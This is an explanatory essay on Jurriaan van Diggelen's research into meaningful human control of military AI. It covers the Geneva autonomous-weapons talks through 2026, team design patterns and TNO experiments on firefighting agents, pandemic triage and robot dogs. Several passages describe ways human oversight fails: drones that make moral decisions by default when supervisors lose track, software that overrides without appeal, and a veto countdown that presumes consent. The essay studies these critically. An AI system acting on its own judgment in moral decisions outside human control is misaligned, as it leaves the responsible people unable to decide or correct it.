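# Jurriaan van Diggelen on Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams

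## Meaningful human control as a property of the whole system

People have meaningful human control over an AI-based system when they control it well enough to make the morally important decisions and answer for them. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person operating them. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a senior researcher at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, studies what meaningful human control should require of those who build and use military AI. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a property of the whole socio-technical system, not of any machine by itself. That system includes the people, machines, interactions, organisation and setting that together produce an outcome. Designers therefore have to work towards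 meaningful human control from the first analysis through to use.

Van Diggelen and his three co-authors wrote that book chapter at TNO. In July 2023 he also chaired several NATO groups on meaningful human control.

### The phrase and the Geneva talks

In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Several humanitarian groups and governments have since recommended similar principles. Van Diggelen's summary of *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, opens with a 2021 UN report suggesting that a drone in Libya's civil war may have chosen its own targets. But van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that the phrase "meaningful human control" is enough to define a ban. States could interpret it in many ways, and a badly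 defined ban might irresponsibly limit the armed forces of the states that accepted it.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties act by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the history of the Group of Governmental Experts, which the parties decided to set up in 2016. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands has chaired the group since 2024 and has taken it through successive drafts of a "rolling text". By September 2026, more than 70 states supported that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). ThePrint reported that the draft under discussion in March 2026 used the phrase "context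 appropriate human judgment and control".

The group met from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2026 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. On the last day, the experts adopted a report by consensus. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari examines that wording closely in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The report is not binding, but diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in over a decade, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends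 with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though not a full record of the progress made.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but no decision on whether they will be legally binding. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The International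 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding one. A rule about human control, whether binding or not, needs some account of what counts as human control.

### Why armed forces want autonomy

For van Diggelen and colleagues, the problem of meaningful human control begins when a machine can act without a person fully controlling it. Remotely piloted drones raise somewhat different ethical questions. The armed drones that the United States used widely after the attacks of 11 September 2001 acted only on a remote operator's command, so people made the decision to release a weapon.

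They give three reasons why a military would want such a machine. The radio link may fail because the robot is indoors or in a tunnel, or because an enemy is jamming the signal. Events may move too fast for a remote operator, as in cyber operations or defence against hypersonic missiles. And there may be too many machines, as in a swarm, to find an operator for each. The same circumstances that make autonomy attractive also make it hardest for a person to step in at the critical moment.

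Even so, people still deal with the machine at some stage, if only to prepare it or give it orders. Most defence organisations therefore think in terms of human-machine teams, in which one or more people and one or more machines work together over time towards a shared objective. The practical question is then how to divide the work, and in particular who makes the moral decisions.

### From a rooftop to a definition

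The chapter's leading example comes from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. The soldiers do not know whether civilians are inside, who could be families, people the Taliban are holding, or people sheltering from the war. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike. They can approach or enter it and aim at the fighters directly, at greater risk to themselves. Or they can withdraw and leave the place to the enemy.

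Van Diggelen and colleagues think that two principles covered in military training, distinction and proportionality, offer little guidance in this case. Distinction requires soldiers to tell combatants from non-combatants, and proportionality requires them to keep the expected collateral damage in proportion to the military objective. Here the soldiers would have to weigh harm to people whose presence they cannot confirm. Small changes in context can also reverse the moral assessment, as a glimpse of a child at a window might.

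"Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams" draws on cases like this to define a moral decision broadly, as any decision that affects human values, among them physical integrity, privacy, safety and equality. The values may be the decision maker's own or someone else's, and the effect may be direct or come further down a chain of decisions. Holding back and delegating to another decision maker also count, so withdrawal in the rooftop case is as much a moral decision as the air strike.

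Defining the category this broadly makes sense because a system that only classifies contacts as friendly or hostile may still lead someone later in the process to use force. But nearly all military decisions affect some human value, and a machine may not make any decision that falls into the category.

For the definition of meaningful human control that follows is a strict one. People are enabled to make all moral decisions, and machines make none. Van Diggelen and colleagues spell this out in three clauses:

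- Enabling people to decide includes giving them the right conditions, such as sufficient time, information and situation awareness (an accurate, current understanding of the surroundings and of what the machine is doing).
- A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people have already made.
- A machine may not behave autonomously in any way that influences the decision's outcome.

The first clause is meant to stop designers from satisfying the definition only formally. Suppose a self-driving car on a motorway suddenly hands full control to its driver because it cannot cope with the traffic. The driver now formally makes the decision but has had no time to take in the situation, so by the chapter's standard the driver is not in control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, in which a person absorbs the blame for a fault in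 the system's design, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

### Control before and during the event

People can meet these conditions at different moments. They exercise prior control before the moral problem arises, for example by giving instructions ahead of a mission. They exercise real-time control when the problem arises or shortly before, for example by switching the machine to remote operation.

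Someone exercising real-time control can use everything known about the situation at that moment, provided the information reaches them, but may have only seconds to think. Someone exercising prior control has time to deliberate and consult, but must predict the circumstances, which gets harder the further ahead they plan. In the rooftop example, a planner at headquarters could decide calmly, days before, whether soldiers may call an air strike on an occupied building, but could not know about this particular building. The soldiers under fire can see it but are in a poor position to deliberate.

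Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend that people make moral decisions as early as they can and keep real-time control for last-minute adjustments. They point out that military command already works this way, since each order in a chain either refines an earlier one in light of new information or redirects the plan. Control may also improve as people work with a system and learn to predict its responses.

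### Why the machine alone cannot settle it

With these terms in place, the argument for locating control in the whole system can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Moral decisions occur all along a chain of command, and no single person makes them all.
2. A person's control over a moral decision is meaningful only with enough time, information and awareness.
3. Nobody can establish either who decides or under what conditions by examining the machine.
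4. So meaningful human control is a relation among people, technology and setting, and it holds or fails over a period of time.

The paper's account of the chain of command draws on a study by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which divides the decisions behind a use of force into 24 stages. They run from the political decision to go to war, through strategy and target selection, to the attack itself. The stages are pictured as an iceberg because only the last ones are visible and do physical harm. A debate confined to the moment of firing leaves out most of the stages where people could have exercised control or failed to.

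The motorway case shows the need for time, information and awareness, which seems hard to deny. The argument depends more on the third premise, which van Diggelen and colleagues defend by comparison with chemical weapons. An inspector can find a banned substance in a shell, but cannot tell from examining a robot whether it is under human control, because the same robot may be under control with one briefing, crew and location but not with another.

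Sari's legal analysis of the Geneva wording independently supports treating control as a property of the whole system. In a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, the components that spot, validate and attack a target may all change with circumstances. The combination that counts as the autonomous weapon is therefore not fixed and cannot necessarily be known in advance. Sari adds that equipment that is not a weapon might have to go through the legal review required for new weapons, merely because it could contribute to an attack. If lawyers cannot say where the machine ends, examining the machine alone will achieve little. However, van Diggelen's account faces the same difficulty, because anyone assessing the whole system must also decide where it ends.

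The technology still matters under this conclusion. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that some systems are so harmful and so unpredictable that no setting or way of using them would be morally acceptable. Facts about a machine can therefore be enough to show that control is absent, but never enough to show that it is present. The argument is compatible with banning certain kinds of machine, but not with certifying that a machine is "under meaningful human control" wherever it is used.

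Three design principles follow from this. Meaningful human control should be a core objective in all phases of analysis, design and evaluation. It affects every part of the socio-technical system, so changing the training or the rules of use may alter it as much as changing the software. It also extends over long periods and includes both prior and real-time control by several people.

### A torpedo, a mine and a vessel

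How well does the definition sort actual weapons? Van Diggelen and colleagues try it on three.

A guided torpedo steers itself towards its target, but van Diggelen and his co-authors would not say that it makes a moral decision on impact, because people made that decision when they launched it. An intelligent naval mine is a less clear case. Its makers or users program it to explode when it recognises a particular acoustic signature, the sound pattern of a ship, so people have described the target without choosing a specific vessel at a specific time. An unmanned surface vessel programmed to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat is further still from the torpedo. Van Diggelen and his co-authors see these cases as a spectrum with no sharp boundary. They say that a weapon's place on it depends on expert judgement about whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

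The problem with the unmanned vessel does seem to be its freedom of interpretation. Calling a contact a threat, unlike matching a sound pattern, means judging what it is likely to do, which is a large part of the decision to attack. The mine may have a different problem. Even if its matching rule were entirely rigid and left nothing to interpret, the people who laid it would not know what the ship was doing when it came past. The ship might be carrying survivors, or the war might be over. Such a mine could meet the definition's requirement that machines make no moral decisions but fail its requirement that people decide with enough information, so an expert who looked only for freedom of interpretation would pass it too easily.

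Read literally, the Geneva characterisation depends on whether a system can select and engage a target without intervention by its operator, so it would seem to cover both the mine and the vessel. Van Diggelen's definition depends instead on whether people made the decision, at any time, under adequate conditions. A weapon could therefore be autonomous in the Geneva sense and still be under meaningful human control if the prior control was good enough.

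### Is the definition too strict?

The clause against any autonomous behaviour that influences a decision's outcome causes more difficulty. Read literally, it would exclude the torpedo, because its steering influences whether the ship sinks. It would also exclude a search robot that finds its own way through a damaged building, because the route affects which victims it reaches first, even though van Diggelen and colleagues name locomotion as a task that machines may perform autonomously.

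On a more charitable reading, "outcome" means what people decide, not everything that happens afterwards. The torpedo then complies with the clause, because its steering does not change the decision to attack that ship. But software that advises a commander still violates it, because an estimate of collateral damage, for example, is supposed to influence the decision. The paper nevertheless allows machines to support moral decisions in this way, with explanations to keep people from trusting the advice too much or too little. It even considers the idea that a machine whose values all come from people might be indirectly under human control, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that machines make no moral decisions.

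Strictness still has some merit. Suppose a system narrows a hundred possible targets to one and asks an officer to approve it. The officer formally makes the decision, but the system has already ruled out the other ninety-nine. A rule that banned only machines that make the final decision would allow this. The clause seems to need a limit on influence that the responsible person cannot notice, understand and correct in time. That limit would permit the damage estimate and prohibit the filter. It would also turn a flat prohibition into a matter of degree, and so leave more to the expert judgement that the spectrum of weapons already depends on.

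### Many hands

A critic who accepts all of this could still object that it makes control too easy to claim. If control is spread over many people and their setting, an inspector has nothing definite to inspect, and everyone involved can blame someone else. The analyst can say they only labelled the contact, the planner that they approved an area and not a target, and the commander that they relied on both.

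Van Diggelen and colleagues recognise the difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be hard or impossible to attribute moral responsibility to any one of them. The researchers reply that armed forces, lawyers and ethicists have dealt with this problem for centuries, and that the existing solutions now need further development. The reply is fair, if limited, because many people would still contribute to the outcome even if an account of control considered only the person who fires the weapon.

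The chapter in effect addresses verification by replacing the general principle with requirements specific enough to measure. Van Diggelen writes that the principle's effectiveness depends on more detailed standards for analysis, design and evaluation. The chapter proposes measuring how much control people feel they have, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later find the team's conduct ethically appropriate. It also draws a comparison with safety research, which has built up training programmes, safety officers, legal norms and technical standards over the years. Like control, safety is not a property of any single component, yet inspectors have been able to check many aspects of it.

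This goes a long way towards answering the complaint that nobody could verify such a property, but it does less to address people disowning their part. Such measurements can show that the analyst, the planner and the commander each had enough time and information for their own decisions, yet the three may still have produced an attack that none of them would accept as theirs. The Geneva drafts had a similar gap. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines in *Box V* (2026), its statement to the March 2026 session. The same draft referred to a "chain of human command and control". Keeping responsibility with people does not determine which of them has it. To settle that, the requirements would also have to specify, before a mission begins, who makes which decision.

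## Team design patterns for dividing moral tasks

Van Diggelen and his co-authors use team design patterns to settle in advance who makes which decision. A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide tasks and hand them over. Designers draw it as a short strip of frames in which figures of people and machines hold up blocks of work, with arrows for changes over time. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) accompanies each drawing with a table of requirements, advantages and drawbacks. The format is simple enough for people from different fields to argue about the same proposal.

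The drawings also include work that designers easily overlook. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021) gives the example of a person switching a machine to autonomous mode. The switch needs a handover phase, and afterwards the person still spends some attention on monitoring the machine in case they have to take the work back.

### One drone, several divisions of labour

Van Diggelen and colleagues explain most of the chapter's patterns with one example. A drone is surveying an area at low altitude, as the operation plan prescribes, when civilians appear. Staying low allows a thorough inspection, while climbing protects the civilians' privacy.

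In one pattern, the drone flies by itself while a person watches. If the person sees civilians, they take over and decide how high the drone should fly. But van der Waa and colleagues point out that someone who supervises too many drones loses track of them, and someone with too little to do becomes drowsy or distracted. Either way, the person misses moral decisions, which the drones then make by default. The person may still be blamed for those decisions.

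Alternatively, a person can set a rule before take-off that the drone must not fly low over civilians. Nobody then has to watch, but the drone has to work out who is a civilian. If it mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it will stay low. The person has settled the moral question, but the drone still makes a classification that affects the outcome, much like the unmanned vessel that decides which contacts are threats.

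Several people can share this prior control. A planner might set a minimum height for the whole operation, and a briefing officer might raise it for a particular village. In another pattern, a person also makes a decision at the last moment, so that they can consider circumstances the planners did not foresee. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that this pattern may also protect drone pilots from the distress of killing at long range. That seems doubtful, since pilots who suffer from it already make the decision at the last moment.

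The machine can also do the watching. In this pattern it uses moral reasoning only to recognise that a moral question has arisen, and then leaves the decision to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested a version of this with 72 participants in a simulated firefighting task. Their software agents estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, using formulas fitted to the ratings of 54 people. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a victim, the formula was:

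M = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted sensitivity, on a scale from zero to six, and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold, D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire, and each is otherwise 0. With 50 minutes left, a temperature above the threshold and a victim far from the fire's source, M is about 4.0. One agent passed decisions to the participant when M was above 3.5, so it would have handed this one over. The other passed them on only when M was above 5.0, so it would have made this decision itself unless the participant stepped in.

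Participants scored higher on meaningful human control when they worked with the lower-threshold agent. The score combined questionnaires with tests of understanding and behaviour. That agent passed 71% of decisions to them and the other only 19%, yet just 53% of participants noticed a difference. Participants came from a university and the researchers' personal contacts, so firefighters might have noticed more. Because the threshold determines which moral decisions people get to make, setting it is itself a moral decision, and one that people have to make under the chapter's definition.

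### Letting the machine decide

In the chapter's last pattern, the drone decides for itself how high to fly. This makes it an artificial moral agent, a machine that uses a computational model of morality to make moral decisions. No one would need to brief it about altitude or watch it.

Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this breaks the rule against machines making moral decisions. They add that a machine that doesn't consciously feel grief, fear or regret may only simulate morality shallowly. But they reply that a machine that takes all its values from people might be indirectly under human control, and that this might be the only feasible kind of prior control for highly capable machines in complex settings.

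The reply succeeds only to the extent that the values officers teach the drone determine its decision. Suppose they teach it that both privacy and thorough inspection matter. Two officers who share those values could still disagree about what to do in a particular village, so the drone would be making the choice. If the officers instead taught it exactly how to trade one value against the other in the circumstances it will meet, they would come close to making the decision themselves, and the drone would be following a detailed rule. The reply therefore works best for the artificial moral agents with the least left to decide. To include the others, van Diggelen and colleagues would have to relax their definition.

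Van der Waa and colleagues describe a version of the pattern in which people repeat the transfer of values from time to time, because values change. In 2020 they thought this version could not be implemented effectively with the technology of the day, and they warned that it might never be possible to elicit people's values adequately.

### Five control patterns and what people need to know

The chapter's patterns support meaningful human control but do not guarantee it, because the people involved also need the right knowledge at the right time. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) is mainly about this need and sets out five patterns, from simplest to most complex.

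| How people exercise control | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person, in real time | Situation awareness | Small reconnaissance drone |
| Several people, in real time | Situation awareness distributed over the group | Reaper drone |
| Precise instructions beforehand | Anticipatory awareness | Harpy loitering munition |
| A goal beforehand | Anticipatory awareness and system understanding | "Slaughterbots" (fictional) |
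| Teaming with the machine | Justified trust in the team | House search with robots (imagined) |

For the operator of a small drone, situation awareness includes ethical and legal matters, such as whose privacy a flight would infringe. A Reaper, a large armed drone, has a pilot and a sensor operator, often joined by a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each may have only part of the necessary awareness, as long as the group has all of it. That condition is too weak by itself, because the pilot may fire before the analyst reports having seen children near the target. Van Diggelen and colleagues do call communication within the crew essential, and the condition should probably require that crew members get the information they need before they act.

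People who give a machine instructions beforehand need anticipatory awareness, the ability to foresee the morally relevant situations it may encounter. The Harpy, for example, is a munition that circles for up to two hours, looking for a radar with a specified signature, and attacks it without further human involvement. Its user has an easier task because they have to predict only two hours ahead and because the Harpy is not meant for highly unpredictable places such as cities.

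Van Diggelen and colleagues use another drone example to show how this kind of control can fail. An operator at a base instructs a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, on a route that avoids the sacred buildings. If the village is as the operator imagined it, the operator has exercised meaningful human control. But if the drone follows its instructions and comes upon a funeral procession, which the instructions didn't cover, the operator may have lost control, because their anticipatory awareness was wrong.

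The example leaves it unclear how much a planner must foresee. If the planner's mental picture only has to match what happens, a careless planner who never thought about funerals would count as in control on any day without one. Elsewhere in the paper, van Diggelen and colleagues require the planner to be capable of anticipating all moral risks in the possible scenarios. That is the better standard for designers, who cannot know what will happen during a mission. Few planners could fully meet it, however, so it is mainly a reason to keep such missions short and confined to predictable places.

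A person who gives the machine a goal also needs system understanding, which means knowing the machine's behaviour well enough to predict how it will turn the goal into actions. They do not need to know how its software works. For example, a driver who enters a destination into a navigation system only needs to know that roads lead there and that the system obeys basic traffic rules.

"Slaughterbots", from a 2017 video that warned about autonomous weapons, are swarms of tiny drones that use facial recognition to find and kill political opponents. To control them, an operator would have to know whether a drone would attack someone surrounded by bystanders, how it would distinguish people who look alike, and what it would do if a face was partly hidden. Van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that any operator could know all this, so they judge the weapon insufficiently controllable and unethical.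 They acknowledge that precise instructions and goals lie on a continuum. A radar signature and a photograph of a face are both descriptions for a sensor to match, but the photograph leaves much more for the machine to work out.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn to understand an AI system. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, cites work in which showing people where an AI system makes errors improved their mental models and the team's performance. But in Verhagen and colleagues' experiment with a simulated fire, understanding of the agent was the component that most often limited a participant's control score (39% of cases), even though the agent was simple and rule-based.

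### Machines as teammates

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose teaming for situations where neither constant supervision nor advance instruction is enough. People and machines work without contact when they can and coordinate when they need to. In their example, two soldiers search a house with two dog-shaped robots, which go ahead into tight and dangerous spaces. One robot finds a hidden compartment. The other uses thermal imaging to find an insurgent in a closet, and the soldiers make the arrest. The soldiers need justified trust that the robots will do the right things and coordinate when necessary. This trust builds slowly, and the soldiers have to stay ready to step in.

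In a 2024 conference paper, van Diggelen and colleagues judged control through teaming "not yet feasible", because even the most sophisticated AI showed only elementary team behaviour. That judgement is out of date for software development, where developers and AI agents now do much of what the paper considered missing, working separately and coordinating when necessary. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes recurring ways developers work with these agents. A developer briefs an agent through a written specification, and the agent can pause to request a specific decision. Developers also combine several agents and set how much autonomy each has.

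Trust is harder to justify in a house search than in software development, where developers can often review an agent's work before anyone uses it and undo much of what goes wrong. Soldiers may have no time for review, and they cannot take back a shot or a frightened family's ordeal. The 2026 evidence therefore weakens the claim that machines cannot behave like teammates, but it does not establish that soldiers would be justified in trusting them with lives at stake.

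### Choosing a pattern

Each of the five control patterns reflects three design choices. People can direct a machine's actions, its goals or the team's joint activity. They can do so during the task, beforehand or intermittently. Control may lie with one person, several people, or people and machines together. Three options for each choice give 27 combinations, and many of those outside the five patterns are also in use. In a car with lane assist, for example, driver and machine both steer in real time. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that their selection may look somewhat arbitrary, but say it covers the most important classes of military system in the debate.

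They recommend the simpler patterns unless there is a compelling reason for a more complex one. Possible reasons are speed, the need for radio silence, poor communication links and the number of machines. Unpredictability and risk favour the simpler patterns, which also make it easier to say who is responsible. The rule might work as follows for a drone sent to photograph a village:

1. The drone flies out over open country with a good link. Nothing calls for speed or silence, so one operator controls it in real time.
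2. Near the village there is too much to watch for one person. A colleague takes over the camera, and the two share real-time control.
3. Enemy jamming will cut the link over the village for ten minutes. This is a reason for prior control, so they plot a route that avoids the sacred buildings.
4. They consider who might be in the streets. If they cannot predict this, they lack the anticipatory awareness that prior control requires. Giving the drone a goal instead would make matters worse, because they would also have to predict how it interprets the goal.
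5. They therefore fly higher, where people on the ground matter less to the decision, or wait until the jamming stops.

At the fourth step, the link favours a more complex pattern while the uncertainty favours a simpler one, and the rule includes no method for weighing them. The sensible reading seems to be that speed, silence, poor links and scale can make a complex pattern necessary without making it safe. If people cannot meet the pattern's conditions, they should change the mission.

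The example also uses different patterns within one mission. In *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), TNO researchers found some support for this in a study of uncrewed naval vessels. Two naval experts tried interfaces with two levels of automation and had no clear overall preference. The researchers then designed a mixture in which the system gathers and interprets information and carries out routine manoeuvres, while people approve safety-critical or escalatory actions. After two more experts evaluated it, the researchers concluded that mixed levels suited the work best, though four experts are too few to settle much.

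The detailed design also lets the system carry out a safety-critical action either after explicit approval or when a visible veto countdown runs out. The countdown is troubling because an operator who is busy elsewhere would appear to have consented. By the chapter's standard, that operator has made the decision only if they had the time and awareness to make it.

### Approved settings or a ban

If no pattern is good enough in some place, the remaining option is to keep the machine out. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the term "moral operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system, as designed, will operate in a morally acceptable way. An armed land robot's domain might include open battlefields but exclude towns, where it is more likely to meet civilians. Navies already restrict the Goalkeeper anti-missile gun's autonomous mode in a similar way. If no setting is acceptable,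 the domain is empty and the system is effectively banned.

They prefer such restrictions to a blanket ban on any weapon that people cannot control under all conditions. Besides the difficulty of verifying control, they raise a moral objection to a ban. It could expose soldiers to direct fire when a robot could have gone in their place, merely because people could not control the robot somewhere else.

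This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, wants to prohibit only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibited weapons would include those whose area or duration of operation people cannot limit. In its *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024), the campaign asks that users be able to anticipate an attack's effects and understand both the weapon and the setting. These requirements are close to anticipatory awareness and system understanding. In November 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, likewise called for a ban on systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

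The disagreement is partly about who sets the limits. An armed force that writes its own list of approved settings can add to it when a war goes badly, while a binding treaty would make that a breach of law. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that civilians would be left "dangerously exposed" if states failed to act decisively. Van Diggelen's approach does not rule out a treaty, which could impose such settings by law.

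The other part covers weapons that target people. Türk wants to ban these too, and Stop Killer Robots would ban them even when people have control, because it considers it dehumanising for a machine to process people through sensors. Both sides would reject the slaughterbot today, but van Diggelen and colleagues reject it because its operator could not predict what it would do. If better facial recognition and testing removed that uncertainty, their objection would be much weaker, but the campaign's would still apply. To rule out such a weapon permanently, they would have to hold that it is morally unacceptable in any setting for a machine to select a person by sensor, however well its operator can predict the result.

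## Designing and testing for control across a system's life

Designers can rarely tell from a drawing of a team design pattern whether people will have the time, knowledge and foresight it requires. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore propose a repeated cycle of analysis, design and evaluation, in which user tests produce requirements for the next version. They think meaningful human control is too complex for a checklist, or for a "waterfall" method in which engineers finish each stage before starting the next.

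### Analysis, design and evaluation

The analysis starts with the technology, because some kinds of AI are easier to control than others. Software that follows preprogrammed instructions, such as that in a guided torpedo, usually behaves predictably. A system that learns from data is less predictable, though engineers have some control in advance by choosing its training examples. Systems that adapt to the people and circumstances around them are the hardest to control.

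Analysts then study the setting by writing scenarios with military experts, including some in which things go wrong. They record who makes which moral decisions, with what information and under how much time pressure. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians work through the scenarios and look for points where values conflict. For example, a robot that searches a house for terrorists may sacrifice the residents' privacy for the safety of the community. Once designers find such a conflict, they can choose a pattern that leaves the decision to a person.

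Evaluation begins in the laboratory, because a failure in the real world might cost lives. Van Diggelen and colleagues name their three measures as follows:

- **Experienced control** is the control people feel they have, according to questionnaires and interviews.
- **Moral ability** is whether they had the expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well. For people who gave instructions beforehand, it depends on how accurately they could predict the moral context.
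- **Values evaluation** is whether they afterwards find that the team's behaviour matched their moral values.

These measures can give conflicting results. An operator may feel fully in control of a drone whose camera has missed a funeral procession, and if the drone happens not to disturb the mourners, the operator will also approve of the outcome. Only the measure of moral ability would reveal the problem, so it probably deserves the most weight.

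None of the three directly measures the other half of the chapter's definition, that machines make no moral decisions. A team might score well even if a machine made every moral decision, as long as everyone was satisfied with the results. Evaluators should therefore also record who made each decision, as Verhagen and colleagues did when they counted the decisions their firefighting agents passed to humans.

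### Soldiers and robot dogs

The chapter includes one trial of the cycle, for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, which concerned a dog-shaped robot similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. The robot is unarmed because the ministry did not envisage arming such machines. Van Diggelen and colleagues gave it the abilities they expected such robots to have about eight years later. It would not need constant supervision but would cope with surprises less well than a person.

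They invented a mission in a fictional country, Maresland, where the UN is trying to restore peace. An explosion has hit a block of flats, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims, and another covertly gathers intelligence on possible perpetrators and tries to prevent a second attack. In the scenario, each team has three soldiers and five robots.

Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality and returned a week later for a workshop on the values at stake. They wanted the robots to play only an auxiliary role, and they considered human judgement critical in deciding which victims to treat first. They also noticed that a robot viewing the scene from 70 centimetres up could miss a victim whom a standing soldier would see. They expected that trust in the robots would grow slowly and could be lost quickly.

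Their objections led to several requirements for the next design.

| What the soldiers objected to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Approving many of the robots' actions would add to their workload | Limit the communication load |
| They did not know what a robot was doing out of sight, or whether one in view was hostile | Support awareness of the robots' location and activities |
| A robot cannot arrest anyone, and the sight of it warns the enemy that troops are near | Keep robots together with people |
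| A robot may be too noisy for covert work | Do not use robots on missions that need silence |
| Missions seldom go to plan | Enable robots to determine when and how to carry out preplanned instructions |

The rule about silence could exclude the robots from half of the scenario, since the second team had to work covertly. It is much better to learn this from a treadmill test with eight people than after buying the robots. The last requirement is more troubling because a robot that decides when an instruction applies has some freedom in interpreting its orders, so it may be making moral decisions and not just carrying out human ones.

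The trial shows that the cycle can uncover problems early. A second round of tests could have examined whether the revised design would give soldiers more control, but the case ends after one round. The first design also did not commit the teams to any particular pattern.

### Control that takes effect later

Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest putting more effort into prior control to reduce the soldiers' workload. An earlier simulation from TNO points to a possible drawback. For *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues asked seven health professionals to assign patients in an imaginary pandemic to intensive care, a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients deteriorated while they waited.

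The participants first sorted 16 patients alone. They then tried three team designs, always in the same order:

1. The software gave advice and the participant decided.
2. The software kept the routine patients and passed the morally difficult ones to the participant, who could change this division.
3. The software decided about every patient while the participant watched, unable to overrule it.

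One participant missed the second design because of a technical fault.

In the second and third designs, the software followed a scoring rule that the participants had helped to set. A questionnaire asked whether they would favour patients by age, profession, gender or family situation. The software then calculated:

Score = S + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄

S is 1 for mild symptoms, 2 for average and 3 for severe. Each A is +0.25 if the patient belongs to the group the participant favours and −0.25 if not, or 0 if the participant chose no priority. A score of at least 2.5 means intensive care, a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 means the ward, and anything lower means home.

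A patient with average symptoms starts at 2, so the four attributes can produce any result from 1 (home) to 3 (intensive care). Suppose a participant favours people under 60, medical staff, women and parents. A 40-year-old female nurse with children and average symptoms scores 3. A childless male accountant of 70 with the same symptoms scores 1. If her symptoms were mild and his severe, both would score 2 and go to the ward. Someone answering four separate questions could easily fail to foresee that the combined answers might cancel out the whole difference between mild and severe illness. That person would lack what the control patterns call system understanding.

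With the advisory software, participants felt in control and responsible for the patients. Many still changed their minds when the advice differed from their own view, because they thought it represented what doctors in general would do. The advice actually reflected the choices of ten non-experts. In the second design, participants valued being able to reassign patients, but most found it hard to keep track because the software could fill beds they wanted for their own patients.

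The third design made participants uncomfortable and left them feeling least responsible. None felt that the questionnaire had given them control, even when they thought the software was following their answers. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel more in control when they quickly see the effects of what they do. That is plausible, but the third design also took away the power to overrule the software, and the study cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of delay.

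Each design also offered explanations, partly to help participants judge how far to trust the software. Participants later said the explanations were useful, but they seldom read them during the task. One remarked, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Van der Waa and colleagues also suspect that some participants trusted the software too much to look. If so, the people who most needed the explanations didn't read them. One remedy they suggest is to show people a simulation of what their instructions would lead to. Some participants might have changed their answers if they had seen the nurse and the accountant on the same ward.

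These findings complicate the chapter's advice to make moral decisions as early as possible. A planner may have good prior control without feeling it, so the participants' discomfort does not prove that they lacked control. But people who do not feel responsible for a machine's decisions have less reason to check them. Armed forces that rely on prior control would need to keep planners involved, perhaps by reviewing the results of their instructions with them.

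### How far advice moves people

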